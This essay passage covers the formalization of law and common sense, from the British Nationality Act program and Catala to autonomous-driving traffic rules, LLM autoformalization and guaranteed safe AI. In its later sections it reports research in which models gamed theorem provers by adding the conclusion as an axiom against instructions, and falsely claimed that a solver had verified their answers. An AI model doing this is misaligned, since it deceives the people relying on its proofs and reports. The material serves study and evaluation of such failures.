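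The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that purpose matters in core cases as well. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to put a fully working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it won't disturb or run over anyone. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller used this example to argue that a rule's words alone can never determine a legal outcome.

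The example supports a weaker conclusion. The rule's wording does cover the truck, but the result seems wrong. Formalizing the rule requires deciding whether roller skates count as vehicles. The truck does count as one, so it needs an exception, which is easier to add if the rule is a default.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student in a group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, about 500 rules in an extended form of the logic behind Prolog. The program did not need an operator for obligation because the Act mostly defines who is a citizen.

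Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In the notation used for the airport, a first attempt at the part about citizens is:

- born(x, UK, d) ∧ onorafter(d, start) ∧ parent(z, x) ∧ citizen(z, d) → citizen(x)

In words, x is a citizen if x was born in the UK on a date d, the Act was in force by d, and some parent z of x was a citizen on d. A second rule covers settled parents by replacing citizen(z, d) with settled(z, d). The Act came into force on January 1, 1983, so if Peter was born in the UK on May 3, 1983, and his father William was a citizen that day, Peter is a citizen.

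The group had to revise this to handle later sections of the Act. Section 1(3) lets some people register if they are not already citizens under the first two subsections, so the program has to record how and when each person became a citizen. Under section 50, a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. So "z is a parent of x" had to become "z is a parent of x on date d", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. Sergot and colleagues write that whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck. The formalization lacked elaboration tolerance, even though the group had the whole text from the start.

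Exceptions were easier. Section 11(1) makes citizens of people who had a certain status just before the Act came into force, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. The group wrote roughly:

- hadstatus(x) ∧ not prevented(x) → citizen(x)

Here "not" is negation as failure, so "not p" holds if every attempt to prove p fails. The program treats anything it can't prove as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. This is reasonable when the statute lists all the exceptions and the program has the relevant facts.

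It goes wrong for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious translation of the part about parents is that it is *not* shown that the baby does *not* have a qualifying parent. Suppose we treat both of these as negation as failure, and nobody knows who the parents are:

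1. The program can't prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It therefore concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. The contrary now counts as shown, so the baby does not become a citizen.

This is the opposite of the Act's intended meaning. The first "not" should mean failure to prove, but the second should be the ordinary ¬ of classical logic. The rule is then one of Reiter's defaults, under which we assume that there is a qualifying parent if this is consistent with what is known. Prolog's logic had no ordinary negation, so the group had the program ask the user whether the parents failed to qualify, but only after both had been identified.

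If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. In translating the Act, Sergot and colleagues found that it has no provision for this, and they note that its drafters don't seem to have thought of it.

The Act also contains vague phrases that it does not define, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program treats them as met and attaches them to its answer as conditions, for example "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." It handles the Secretary of State's discretion in the same way, by making a rule depend on what the minister decides. The program can therefore identify the judgments the law requires, but someone else has to make them.

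Much of the Act could be translated because these phrases occur only at the lowest level of detail and most of the Act depends on more concrete matters, such as dates and places of birth. There is less evidence that the translation is correct. The group tried the program on a limited number of real and hypothetical people, and by the end of 1983 only about 150 of the rules were running. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program* (2022), an assessment from a research project on law and computing, classes the program as a proof of concept.

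### Exceptions in tax and benefit law

Tax and benefit offices use programs to calculate what people owe or receive, so if the law is mistranslated into code, people can lose money. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language of the same name for this kind of law. Each paragraph of the statute has its own piece of code, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them side by side. The language is built on a default logic with priorities, because statutes often give a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another.

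Section 121 of the US tax code is a typical case. People who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and some married couples who file a joint return can exclude up to $500,000. In outline, the code has two parts:

- General rule: the limit is $250,000.
- Exception, if the sellers file jointly and meet the conditions for couples: the limit is $500,000.

A single seller with a gain of $400,000 has $150,000 left to declare, while a qualifying couple with the same gain has nothing to declare. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, a Catala program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. In Reiter's logic, the same situation could produce two extensions. An error message is more useful here because a tax office has to issue a single bill.

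When Catala's developers encoded the rules for French family benefits, they found an error in the official implementation. This is good evidence that formalizing a statute can be useful even when a working program already exists. They also proved that the main step in compiling a Catala program preserves its meaning. That proof doesn't show that the Catala text matches the statute, so a lawyer has to read both.

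Catala is meant only for the computational parts of the law. A seller who divides the year between two houses may not know which one counts as the main home, and the program can calculate the tax on the sale only after someone has decided.

### A safe distance on the autobahn

An automated car needs exact rules in advance because there is no time to get legal advice while driving. Under section 4 of the German road traffic regulations, drivers must, as a rule, keep far enough back to be able to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The driver in front must not brake hard without a good reason. The section doesn't give a number for this distance or for what counts as braking hard.

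In 2020 a group at the Technical University of Munich supplied the numbers. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, combined the regulations with an international convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers could check, and then translated it into temporal logic, which has operators for time. Three of these operators are enough for the rule about distance:

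- always(p): p is true now and at every later moment.
- before(p): p was true at the previous moment.
- recently(p): p was true at some moment in the last three seconds.

Let e be the automated car and o any other vehicle. The rule is:

- always(samelane(e, o) ∧ infront(o, e) ∧ ¬recently(cutin(o, e) ∧ before(¬cutin(o, e))) → safedistance(e, o))

A vehicle has just started to cut in if it is cutting in now and wasn't a moment ago. In words, the automated car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last three seconds. The exception gives the car time to drop back when another vehicle pulls in front of it.

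The safe distance is how far the car behind travels before it stops, minus how far the car in front travels. If the car behind is moving at speed v, needs time t to react and brakes at rate a, and the car in front is moving at speed w and brakes at rate b, then:

- safe distance = vt + v²/2a − w²/2b

The group set t to 0.3 seconds, a to 10 m/s² and b to 10.5 m/s². If both cars are moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is 6 + 20 − 19.05, or about 7 meters.

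The group used a threshold of 2 m/s² to define braking "without reason". If no vehicle is ahead in its lane, a car brakes unnecessarily when it slows down at more than that rate. If the vehicle ahead is at a safe distance, the car may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle does. If the vehicle ahead is too close, any braking is allowed. The formula includes only vehicles, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates it.

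The printed definition also seems to contain an error. It has the form "a car brakes unnecessarily if and only if (it is slowing down → …)", where → should be ∧. As in one of the translations of Jones's story, a statement with → is true whenever its first half is false, so every car at a steady speed would count as braking unnecessarily. The group's software can't have used this version, because the group found that about 95 percent of drivers obeyed the rule. But such an error is easy to make and hard to notice, even when lawyers have approved a verbal version of the formula.

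The group tested its rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly filmed by drone on German highways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 22% |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 5% |
| At least one of the rules tested | 63% |

The distance rule was already lenient, because people take longer than 0.3 seconds to react. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance at 20 m/s would be about 21 meters, and more drivers would have failed to keep it. Either a large share of drivers break the law every few seconds, or the formula is stricter than the law as police and courts apply it, and we can't tell which from the recordings. But the regulation begins with "as a rule", while the formula allows only one exception.

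*SanDRA* (2025) still uses the rule to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, because a model that reads the rules in its prompt may interpret them ambiguously.

### Two versions of a vague rule

Maierhofer and colleagues replaced each vague term with one sharp boundary. A project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) instead formalized 111 German rules for highway driving in two versions each, one to detect cases that certainly comply with the rule and the other to detect cases that certainly violate it. At 20 m/s, for example, we might count any gap above 60 meters as certainly safe and any gap below 7 meters as certainly unsafe. The program gives no verdict on gaps in between.

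This preserves Hart's penumbra, which suits someone reviewing a recording after an accident but is less useful to a car that has to choose a distance now. The car can stay in the certainly safe region, but in heavy traffic other drivers will keep filling the gap. The approach also requires drawing two boundaries instead of one.

Under rule 171 of the British Highway Code, a driver at a stop sign must stop behind the line and wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) translates this rule into Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run. It is easy to check whether a car has stopped behind the line, but "safe gap" is a more nuanced term. The paper notes that automated systems may not be able to handle such terms, though people can.

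### What counts as reasonable

Traffic law also contains a more general duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as an attempt to make this duty exact. They point out that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every accident, since a car boxed in on a highway can't stop other cars from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee that the automated car never causes an accident.

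For a car following another in the same lane, RSS uses nearly the same formula as the Munich group, but it also allows for the possibility that the car behind speeds up before it reacts. Suppose both cars are moving at 20 m/s, and we make four assumptions:

- The car behind takes 1 second to react.
- During that second it accelerates by at most 2 m/s².
- After that it brakes by at least 4 m/s².
- The car in front brakes by at most 8 m/s².

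The worst case then goes like this:

1. While reacting, the car behind travels 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 meters and reaches 22 m/s.
2. It then needs 22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 meters to stop.
3. The car in front needs only 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 meters.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

If the gap falls below this, the car behind has one second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the car in front doesn't brake harder than assumed or roll backward. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof for cars in one lane.

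Four numbers have replaced the word "reasonable", but choosing them still requires judgment. Different choices change the safe distance without changing the formula or its proof. If we assume that the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² or more, instead of 4 or more, the safe distance falls to about 26 meters. It rises to 81.5 meters if we assume that the car in front could stop instantly, as it might if it hit a wall.

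Other researchers have made "safe distance" exact with a simple time gap. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applies a three-second gap to the same German regulation, and *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) cites the British guideline of two seconds. At 20 m/s, the results are very different:

| What "safe distance" means | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
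| The Munich group's formula and values | 7 m |
| Two-second gap | 40 m |
| RSS with the values above | 56.5 m |
| Three-second gap | 60 m |

Greater caution also reduces how many cars a road can carry. If cars are 4.5 meters long and keep 56.5 meters apart at 20 m/s, a lane can carry about 1,180 an hour. If they keep 26 meters apart, it can carry about twice as many. Logic can't determine how much risk is worth accepting to move more cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the numbers involves this kind of trade-off, and argue that regulators should set them.

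Exact numbers have an advantage over "reasonable care" because people can argue about them before anyone gets hurt. But somebody has to choose them before knowing the circumstances. A court can consider wet leaves and worn tires after an accident, whereas RSS can account for them only if someone has provided different values for those conditions and the car can detect them.

### Crossing the solid line

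Rules can conflict, and sometimes the law determines which one takes priority. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well AI systems reason about several traffic rules at once, describes a vehicle approaching with a siren and flashing lights. The correct answer is to pull over, even though this disrupts traffic, because the law gives emergency vehicles the right of way.

A harder case is a van that has broken down in front of an automated car, which can pass it only by crossing a solid center line. Engineers often handle conflicts between rules with a rulebook that ranks them. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for German highway rules. It gives the lowest rank to the rule against driving faster than the traffic to one's left, on the grounds that this rule is mainly about efficiency. Others might rank it higher for safety, because a driver moving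 into the right lane could hit a car passing on that side.

For the van, we need at least three rules:

- Don't hit anything.
- Don't cross a solid line.
- Keep moving.

One way to use a ranking is lexicographic, the approach named in the title of *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). The planner compares possible routes by the top rule and uses the next rule only to break ties. If we rank the rules in the order above, the car waits behind the van until somebody tows the van away, because no delay is long enough to outweigh crossing the line. If we swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line to pass a slow tractor, even to save a few seconds, whenever it can do so without a collision. Neither order gives the right result in both cases.

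An explicit exception works better. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system by Manas and Paschke that layers exceptions above its basic rules. One exception permits a car to cross a solid line to get around a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", which gives the right answer for both the van and the tractor.

But "stalled" has an open texture too. A van with a dead engine is stalled, and a line of cars at a red light is not. A van whose driver is unloading a sofa might be stalled, and so might a garbage truck that moves ten meters every half minute. Hart would have expected this. The exception exists to keep traffic from being stuck for too long, and whoever wrote it may not have decided how much delay is acceptable.

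People don't agree about moving obstacles either. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports what experts thought about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with a double yellow line. Several thought the car should overtake, although they acknowledged this might be illegal. They argued that following too closely can make the cyclist nervous and that waiting can frustrate people in the car. Some said they would take control and pass the cyclist themselves.

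A manufacturer that programs its cars to cross the line in such cases is deciding in advance to break a rule, and may be held responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) reported that from July 1, 2026, police in California could issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously they could cite only a human driver, so officers in San Bruno who saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn could not issue a ticket. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews each notice and investigates if necessary. The officer and the department apply the traffic code, so a manufacturer could receive a notice even if its car satisfied every formula in its software.

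## Can language models supply the knowledge that axioms leave out?

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text, chiefly to predict the next word. In training, it picks up a great deal of everyday knowledge that nobody has written as axioms. We can use this knowledge in two ways. We can ask the model a question and act on its answer, using the model in place of axioms and giving up proof. Or we can have the model translate ordinary language into a formal language (autoformalization) and leave the deduction to a theorem prover. The conclusions are then proved, but only from the formulas the model wrote.

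### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque, co-author of the textbook that explains successor state axioms, proposed a test of common sense. He named it after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Each question comes from a pair of nearly identical sentences:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

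"It" refers to the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other, although the grammar is the same. As with Janet's kite, the reader has to know something about the world. Levesque hoped that programs couldn't pass the test by exploiting word statistics, and for some years none passed. In the preliminary round of a 2016 competition, the best entry answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models were scoring above 90 percent, close to human performance.

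The test was easier than Levesque intended. The best models had been trained on thousands of similar questions, and the original questions had been online for years. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a model has the knowledge in Davis's axioms about boxes, but it shows that a machine can get the answers right without such axioms. Today's models also handle new sentences of this kind in ordinary conversation.

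### From "must" to "may"

It is less clear how well models draw conclusions about what people ought to do. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares inferences about obligation and permission with inferences of the same form about certainty and possibility. For example, the step from "you must" to "you may" has the same form as the step from "it is certain" to "it is possible". Some of the paper's problems have one premise, and others have two, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is not a first-year student". These two premises don't imply that Mia need not submit any assignments.

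They gave about 2,000 problems to five models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4o did best on the problems about norms:

| Problems | No worked examples | One worked example per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One premise, about norms | 84% | 97% |
| One premise, about certainty | 94% | 92% |
| Two premises, about norms | 78% | 92% |
| Two premises, about certainty | 63% | 84% |

The errors were inconsistent. Without worked examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 34 of 60 problems, but it accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory" in all 60.

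Part of the explanation is the English wording of some problems, which expressed permission as "can choose to". Given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that they "can choose to" do so. That answer is sensible, since "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to, but in KD, the standard deontic logic, "permitted" means only "not forbidden".

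The scoring also departs from KD in three patterns. The first is Ross's inference about the letter. GPT-4o accepted 24 of 40 inferences of this kind, such as the one from "You must pay your taxes" to "You must pay your taxes or evade them". All 40 are valid in KD, but the benchmark counts accepting them as a mistake because people find them wrong. The other two patterns concern permission. Most people would infer from "You may travel to Japan or France" that you may travel to Japan, and the benchmark counts this inference as correct, but it isn't valid in KD. The step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance" is valid in KD, but the benchmark counts it as incorrect. These three patterns make up 160 of the 640 one-premise problems about norms, so a flawless KD prover would score 75 percent on the 640. GPT-4o scored higher, so by this benchmark it captures what English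 sentences convey better than KD does.

Everyday knowledge can also make a model worse at judging whether a conclusion follows. On the same 640 problems, GPT-4o was right 94 percent of the time when the content was sensible, but only 72 percent of the time when it contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on whether it is believable, but people also confuse the two. This mistake matters if we want the model to check an argument for a surprising conclusion.

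### Was Dreyfus right?

These successes support Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules. He said that people don't find what matters by consulting stored facts, and that nobody could write down all their background knowledge. Lenat's staff spent more than 2,000 person-years trying to write it down. Later, neural networks, which Dreyfus had come to welcome, learned to tell whether a pronoun referred to the trophy or the suitcase, though nobody had given them axioms about either. Like Freeman's rabbit, a trained network doesn't search through a list of facts, because its training has already shaped its response.

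They also count against the argument Dreyfus made with his brother that a network could learn to generalize as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Dreyfus's own example was that chairs make sense to us because our knees bend and we get tired. A language model has no body, yet it can explain why people sit differently at an interview than in a bar. It shouldn't be able to do that if this kind of knowledge requires a body.

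A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the model's answers come from people with bodies, who wrote the text it was trained on. This is true, but a defender who says so concedes that much of what we learn through our bodies can reach a machine through sentences. McCarthy might have hoped for this when he pointed out that people communicate mainly in declarative sentences. Williams's 1973 phrase, "some weak but adequate version" of human knowledge, describes the result fairly well.

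A language model can describe how to sit without being able to sit, so text alone doesn't refute what Dreyfus said about physical skill. Language models also don't settle whether anyone can state the background as facts and rules. A network's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as sentences. A long list of rules may describe how it responds to stories about presents, or there may be no list that anyone could use. This limits its use to someone who wants a proof, because a prover needs premises written as sentences.

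### Letting the model write the premises

We can ask the model for those premises. Farjami and colleagues, whose example about a feverish patient appeared earlier, built a system that works like this:

1. A language model translates some premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows into formulas.
2. Software checks that the formulas are grammatical and consistent.
3. A theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion.
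4. If it fails, the model sees which step failed and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

They tried this on 103 cases, 47 of them in medical ethics, with GPT-4o and an older DeepSeek model. They used four logics: first-order logic, KD, a logic of ranked worlds, and Carmo and Jones's logic of actual and ideal obligations. GPT-4o with KD did best, finding a proof in 80 of the 103 cases (77.67 percent). First-order logic did worst overall but best on commonsense problems.

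These percentages measure how many proofs were completed, and a logic with more built-in principles allows more proofs to be completed. KD includes the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", while in first-order logic somebody has to add it as a premise. Building it in saves work when the text relies on that principle. But the same axiom rules out conflicting duties, whether or not the author of the text believes that duties never conflict, so the proof will depend on an assumption that nobody stated.

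Before the rewriting, the explanation in the patient's case is that her feverish confusion undercuts her refusal of lifesaving treatment, so the reason to treat her remains. None of the four logics has a device for undercutting, and the system found no proof with three of them.

It succeeded with Carmo and Jones's logic because GPT-4o added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide lifesaving treatment "takes precedence". The resulting formula is a conditional obligation to treat, given that the refusal is not autonomous. The verdict is right for this patient, but the formula no longer mentions whether the treatment does any good. The prover did not detect that, as written, the formula would also require a useless treatment for the next confused patient and override the document that her sister brings.

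### What a prover can't see

A prover checks whether each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. It can't check the premises this way because nothing comes before them. If a model reverses an if-then statement, the prover will usually fail to reach the conclusion or reach a different one. But the prover will accept a proof that rests on a false premise the model added, even one that makes the conclusion easy to reach, because the proof is still valid.

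Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models take advantage of this. One of their problems has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A faithful translation of the premise and the conclusion is:

- mostmedalsin(US, Tokyo)
- mostmedalsat(US, lastgames)

Even if we add that these games took place in Tokyo, the conclusion doesn't follow without a bridging rule, which nobody had stated:

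- heldin(e, p) ∧ mostmedalsin(c, p) → mostmedalsat(c, e)

If event e was held in place p, and country c won the most medals in p, then c won the most medals at e. (This isn't strictly true either, since Tokyo has hosted the summer games twice, so it should be a default.)

DeepSeek-R1 avoided the difficulty by translating the premise as mostmedalsat(US, lastgames), which is the conclusion. Its notes acknowledge that this would make the theorem trivial. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't find a proof, and then added the conclusion as an axiom. Both proofs are valid, because any sentence follows from itself. Despite its proof, GPT-5 then answered "uncertain".

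Such behavior was rare when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. In 303 problems, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating, even when they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer without cheating.

The results were different when the model had to finalize its translation before proving the conclusion in a separate step. The instructions for that step prohibited changes to the axioms, but GPT-5 added some in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these additions. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion. In 17, it was everyday knowledge missing from the premises, which one might want a language model to supply, although this task did not call for it.

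A program can catch added axioms by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't catch errors in the original translation. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second language model assigned to look for mistranslations missed the error. In seven of the problems, the original premises were contradictory, so a faithful translation allowed proofs of both the conclusion and its negation.

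### Assumptions that a contract leaves out

The puzzles in that study are short and fairly artificial. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses real legal text, from confidentiality agreements. It draws on an existing collection that pairs passages from such agreements with statements, and labels each statement as following from the passage, contradicting it, or neither. Wang and colleagues relabeled 400 pairs by the strict standard of logic. They changed 71 labels from "follows" to "neither" and 18 from "contradicts" to "neither", usually because the original label depended on something that isn't in the passage.

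One passage covers everything that a party discloses, in whatever form it is disclosed or recorded. A lawyer would agree at once that confidential information may therefore include what someone says aloud. Wang and colleagues chose the label "neither" because the conclusion requires the assumption that speaking is a way of disclosing. That seems too strict to me, because anyone who understands the word "disclose" knows that people can do it by speaking. But a prover can't use that fact until somebody writes it down, and logic has no rule for separating the meaning of a word from an extra assumption. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, and most of their disagreements were of this kind.

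Five models then labeled the pairs in several ways. In one, the model answered directly. In another, it translated the passage and the statement into formulas, and a program called Z3 worked out the answer. Z3 tests whether formulas can all be true together, so a statement follows from a passage if the passage and the statement's negation can't both be true. In a third, the model gave its own verdict on its formulas, although its instructions were to run the solver. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of the five:

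| Who gives the answer | Correct | Said "follows" when the label was "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| The model, directly | 63% | 20% |
| The model, from its formulas | 83% | 9% |
| Z3, from the same formulas | 75% | 4% |

With all five models, Z3 was less accurate than the model's own verdict on the same formulas, although it drew fewer unsupported conclusions with every model except GPT-OSS-120B. Z3 was probably less accurate at least partly because the formulas left out information that a model can supply after reading the passage.

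This makes the model's verdict useful but misleading. Models often reported that a statement followed from the passage, or contradicted it, when Z3 returned "neither". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15 percent of cases with the model that did it least and 52 percent with the model that did it most (29 percent excluding formulas that wouldn't run). A lawyer who read such a report would think that a solver had verified the model's guess.

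The models also added axioms. One passage requires a party to return all materials on request, and the question was whether that party may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation included rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the contract, none of which the passage supports. The prompt had told the models to state the assumptions that such contracts rely on, and they did, but they could not reliably identify which ones applied to this contract.

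### Translating there and back

Without a correct formal version to compare with, we can at least check a translation for consistency by translating it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a rule into logic, translate that back into English without seeing the original, and translate the new English into logic again. The Z3 solver checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. If they weren't, a model judged which of the three translations was wrong and tried to repair it.

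They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Before any repairs, between 45 and 67 percent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the code. After repairs, between 79 and 86 percent passed. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the source of its own errors because it nearly always attributed them to the initial translation. When Claude located GPT-5.2's errors instead, 91 percent of the traffic rules and 95 percent of the wildlife rules passed.

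A rule can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus unless a police officer waves them on, and the first formal version leaves out the exception. The English version made from it won't mention a police officer, so the second formal version will match the first. The repairs also aim to make the two formal versions agree, so a high pass rate is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

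Amrollahi and colleagues therefore had another language model compare each original rule with its English retranslation. The model judged the retranslation to be unrelated to the original or in conflict with it for about 16 percent of the passing rules and 29 percent of the failing ones. These figures are approximate because the retranslations were wordy and the comparison was unreliable. One of the researchers also read the formal versions of 25 rules without knowing which had passed, and found 13 of the 14 passing rules and 8 of the 11 failing ones fully correct. The others had minor errors. This small sample suggests that passing is an encouraging sign, but that failing often doesn't indicate an error.

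Exceptions caused some of the most persistent failures. The retranslation would turn a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, and the final translation then reversed the clause's meaning. The system also handles each rule separately, so it can miss a definition in another section. The British Nationality Act program had the same difficulty when a later section changed who counted as a parent.

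### Five agents and a lawyer

Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) relied on review instead in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*. One AI agent reads an article of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and writes three things: a short story that raises a yes-or-no legal question, a list of facts from the story, and a formal rule with conditions and exceptions. Four other agents score the result from 0 to 100 on the story, the format, the logic and the law. The draft goes back for revision until the average score passes 70, and then people review it.

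The human review is necessary, because an average can hide a serious fault. A draft that scores 95 on the story, the format and the logic, and 0 on the law, has an average of 71 and passes. Nguyen and colleagues report that the agents did well when a legal rule depends on clear triggers, such as whether someone has asked for a copy of their data. They did poorly in four kinds of cases:

- **Absolute rights.** People can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the company has to stop. A rule format with a slot for exceptions invites a model to fill it.
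- **Narrow exceptions.** A model may write an exception more broadly than the law does, and in this format an exception that applies always defeats the rule.
- **Violations by omission.** The program treats any fact that isn't on the list as not established. If a story doesn't mention that a company reported a data breach, the company may have failed to report it, or the author may just have left it out.
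- **Procedures and rights.** Companies must normally answer a request for data within a month. If a model makes a timely answer one of the conditions of the right, a company can abolish the right by ignoring the request.

The illustrations are mine. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the choice of what to represent rather than to bad logic. For example, a logical check would not reveal a problem with the last rule, because the conclusion that the customer has no right follows from it.

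### Which failures will better models fix?

Some of these failures are already disappearing. After three attempts at correction, 29 percent of the solver programs written by Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, were still unusable, compared with none of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better models should also swap fewer names and drop fewer exceptions. Preventing false reports about what a solver found doesn't require a better model, since software can run the solver and print its answer.

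Even a perfect translation would leave out the premise connecting Tokyo to the Olympics, because the text doesn't state it, and the conclusion wouldn't follow without it. A good model will often know what to add, because it learned that sort of everyday knowledge from text. A sensible guess is enough for a question about medals, but for a contract, somebody has to decide whether the parties agreed to the assumption, and knowing what most people would assume doesn't settle that.

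Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to look for the smallest set of extra axioms that would change its answer, then showing those axioms to a lawyer. For the passage about disclosure, the answer might be "It follows, if speaking is a way of disclosing", which the lawyer could confirm in a few seconds. The Nationality Act program gave similar conditional answers.

The lawyer will see only assumptions that the model's vocabulary can express. If the formulas about the feverish patient have no predicate for a refusal written in advance, no set of extra axioms will mention one until somebody thinks of such a document and adds the predicate.

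## What does a proof of safety show about a system in the real world?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets its specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as acceptable. Suppose a program takes two numbers, x and y, and returns x if x > y and y otherwise. Its specification is that the result must be one of the two numbers and at least as large as both. If x > y, the program returns x, which is the larger. Otherwise it returns y, which is at least as large as x. These two cases cover every input, so the program always meets its specification. With 32-bit numbers, a tester would have to try about 18 billion billion pairs to be equally sure.

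Proofs about real software are far longer. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) say in *Pre-QED* that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. AI agents can now write many such proofs, and a separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent. But as with the contracts that language models translated, the check can't show whether the formulas mean what people intended. A proof about how a system affects its surroundings also needs formulas that describe those surroundings.

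### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to apply this method to AI systems that could do great harm. They argue that testing isn't enough, because testers can miss a failure that somebody else later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The proposal has three components:

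- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit

Without a world model, we can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, we could prove that a pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams, but not that it never poisons a patient, because that also depends on the patient.

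The guarantee is therefore relative to the world model and the specification. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, give names to what this leaves open. Adapting their notation, we can compare four sets of possible histories of a system and its surroundings:

- W: the histories that could really happen
- M: the histories that the world model allows
- R: the histories that the specification accepts
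- I: the histories that the people responsible would accept

A proof establishes that M lies within R, written M ⊆ R. People want to know whether W ⊆ I, which follows if all three links in this chain hold:

- W ⊆ M ⊆ R ⊆ I

The proof doesn't establish W ⊆ M or R ⊆ I. If something can happen where the system runs that the world model leaves out, W ⊆ M fails. This is a model gap. If the specification accepts something that people would reject, R ⊆ I fails. This is a requirement gap.

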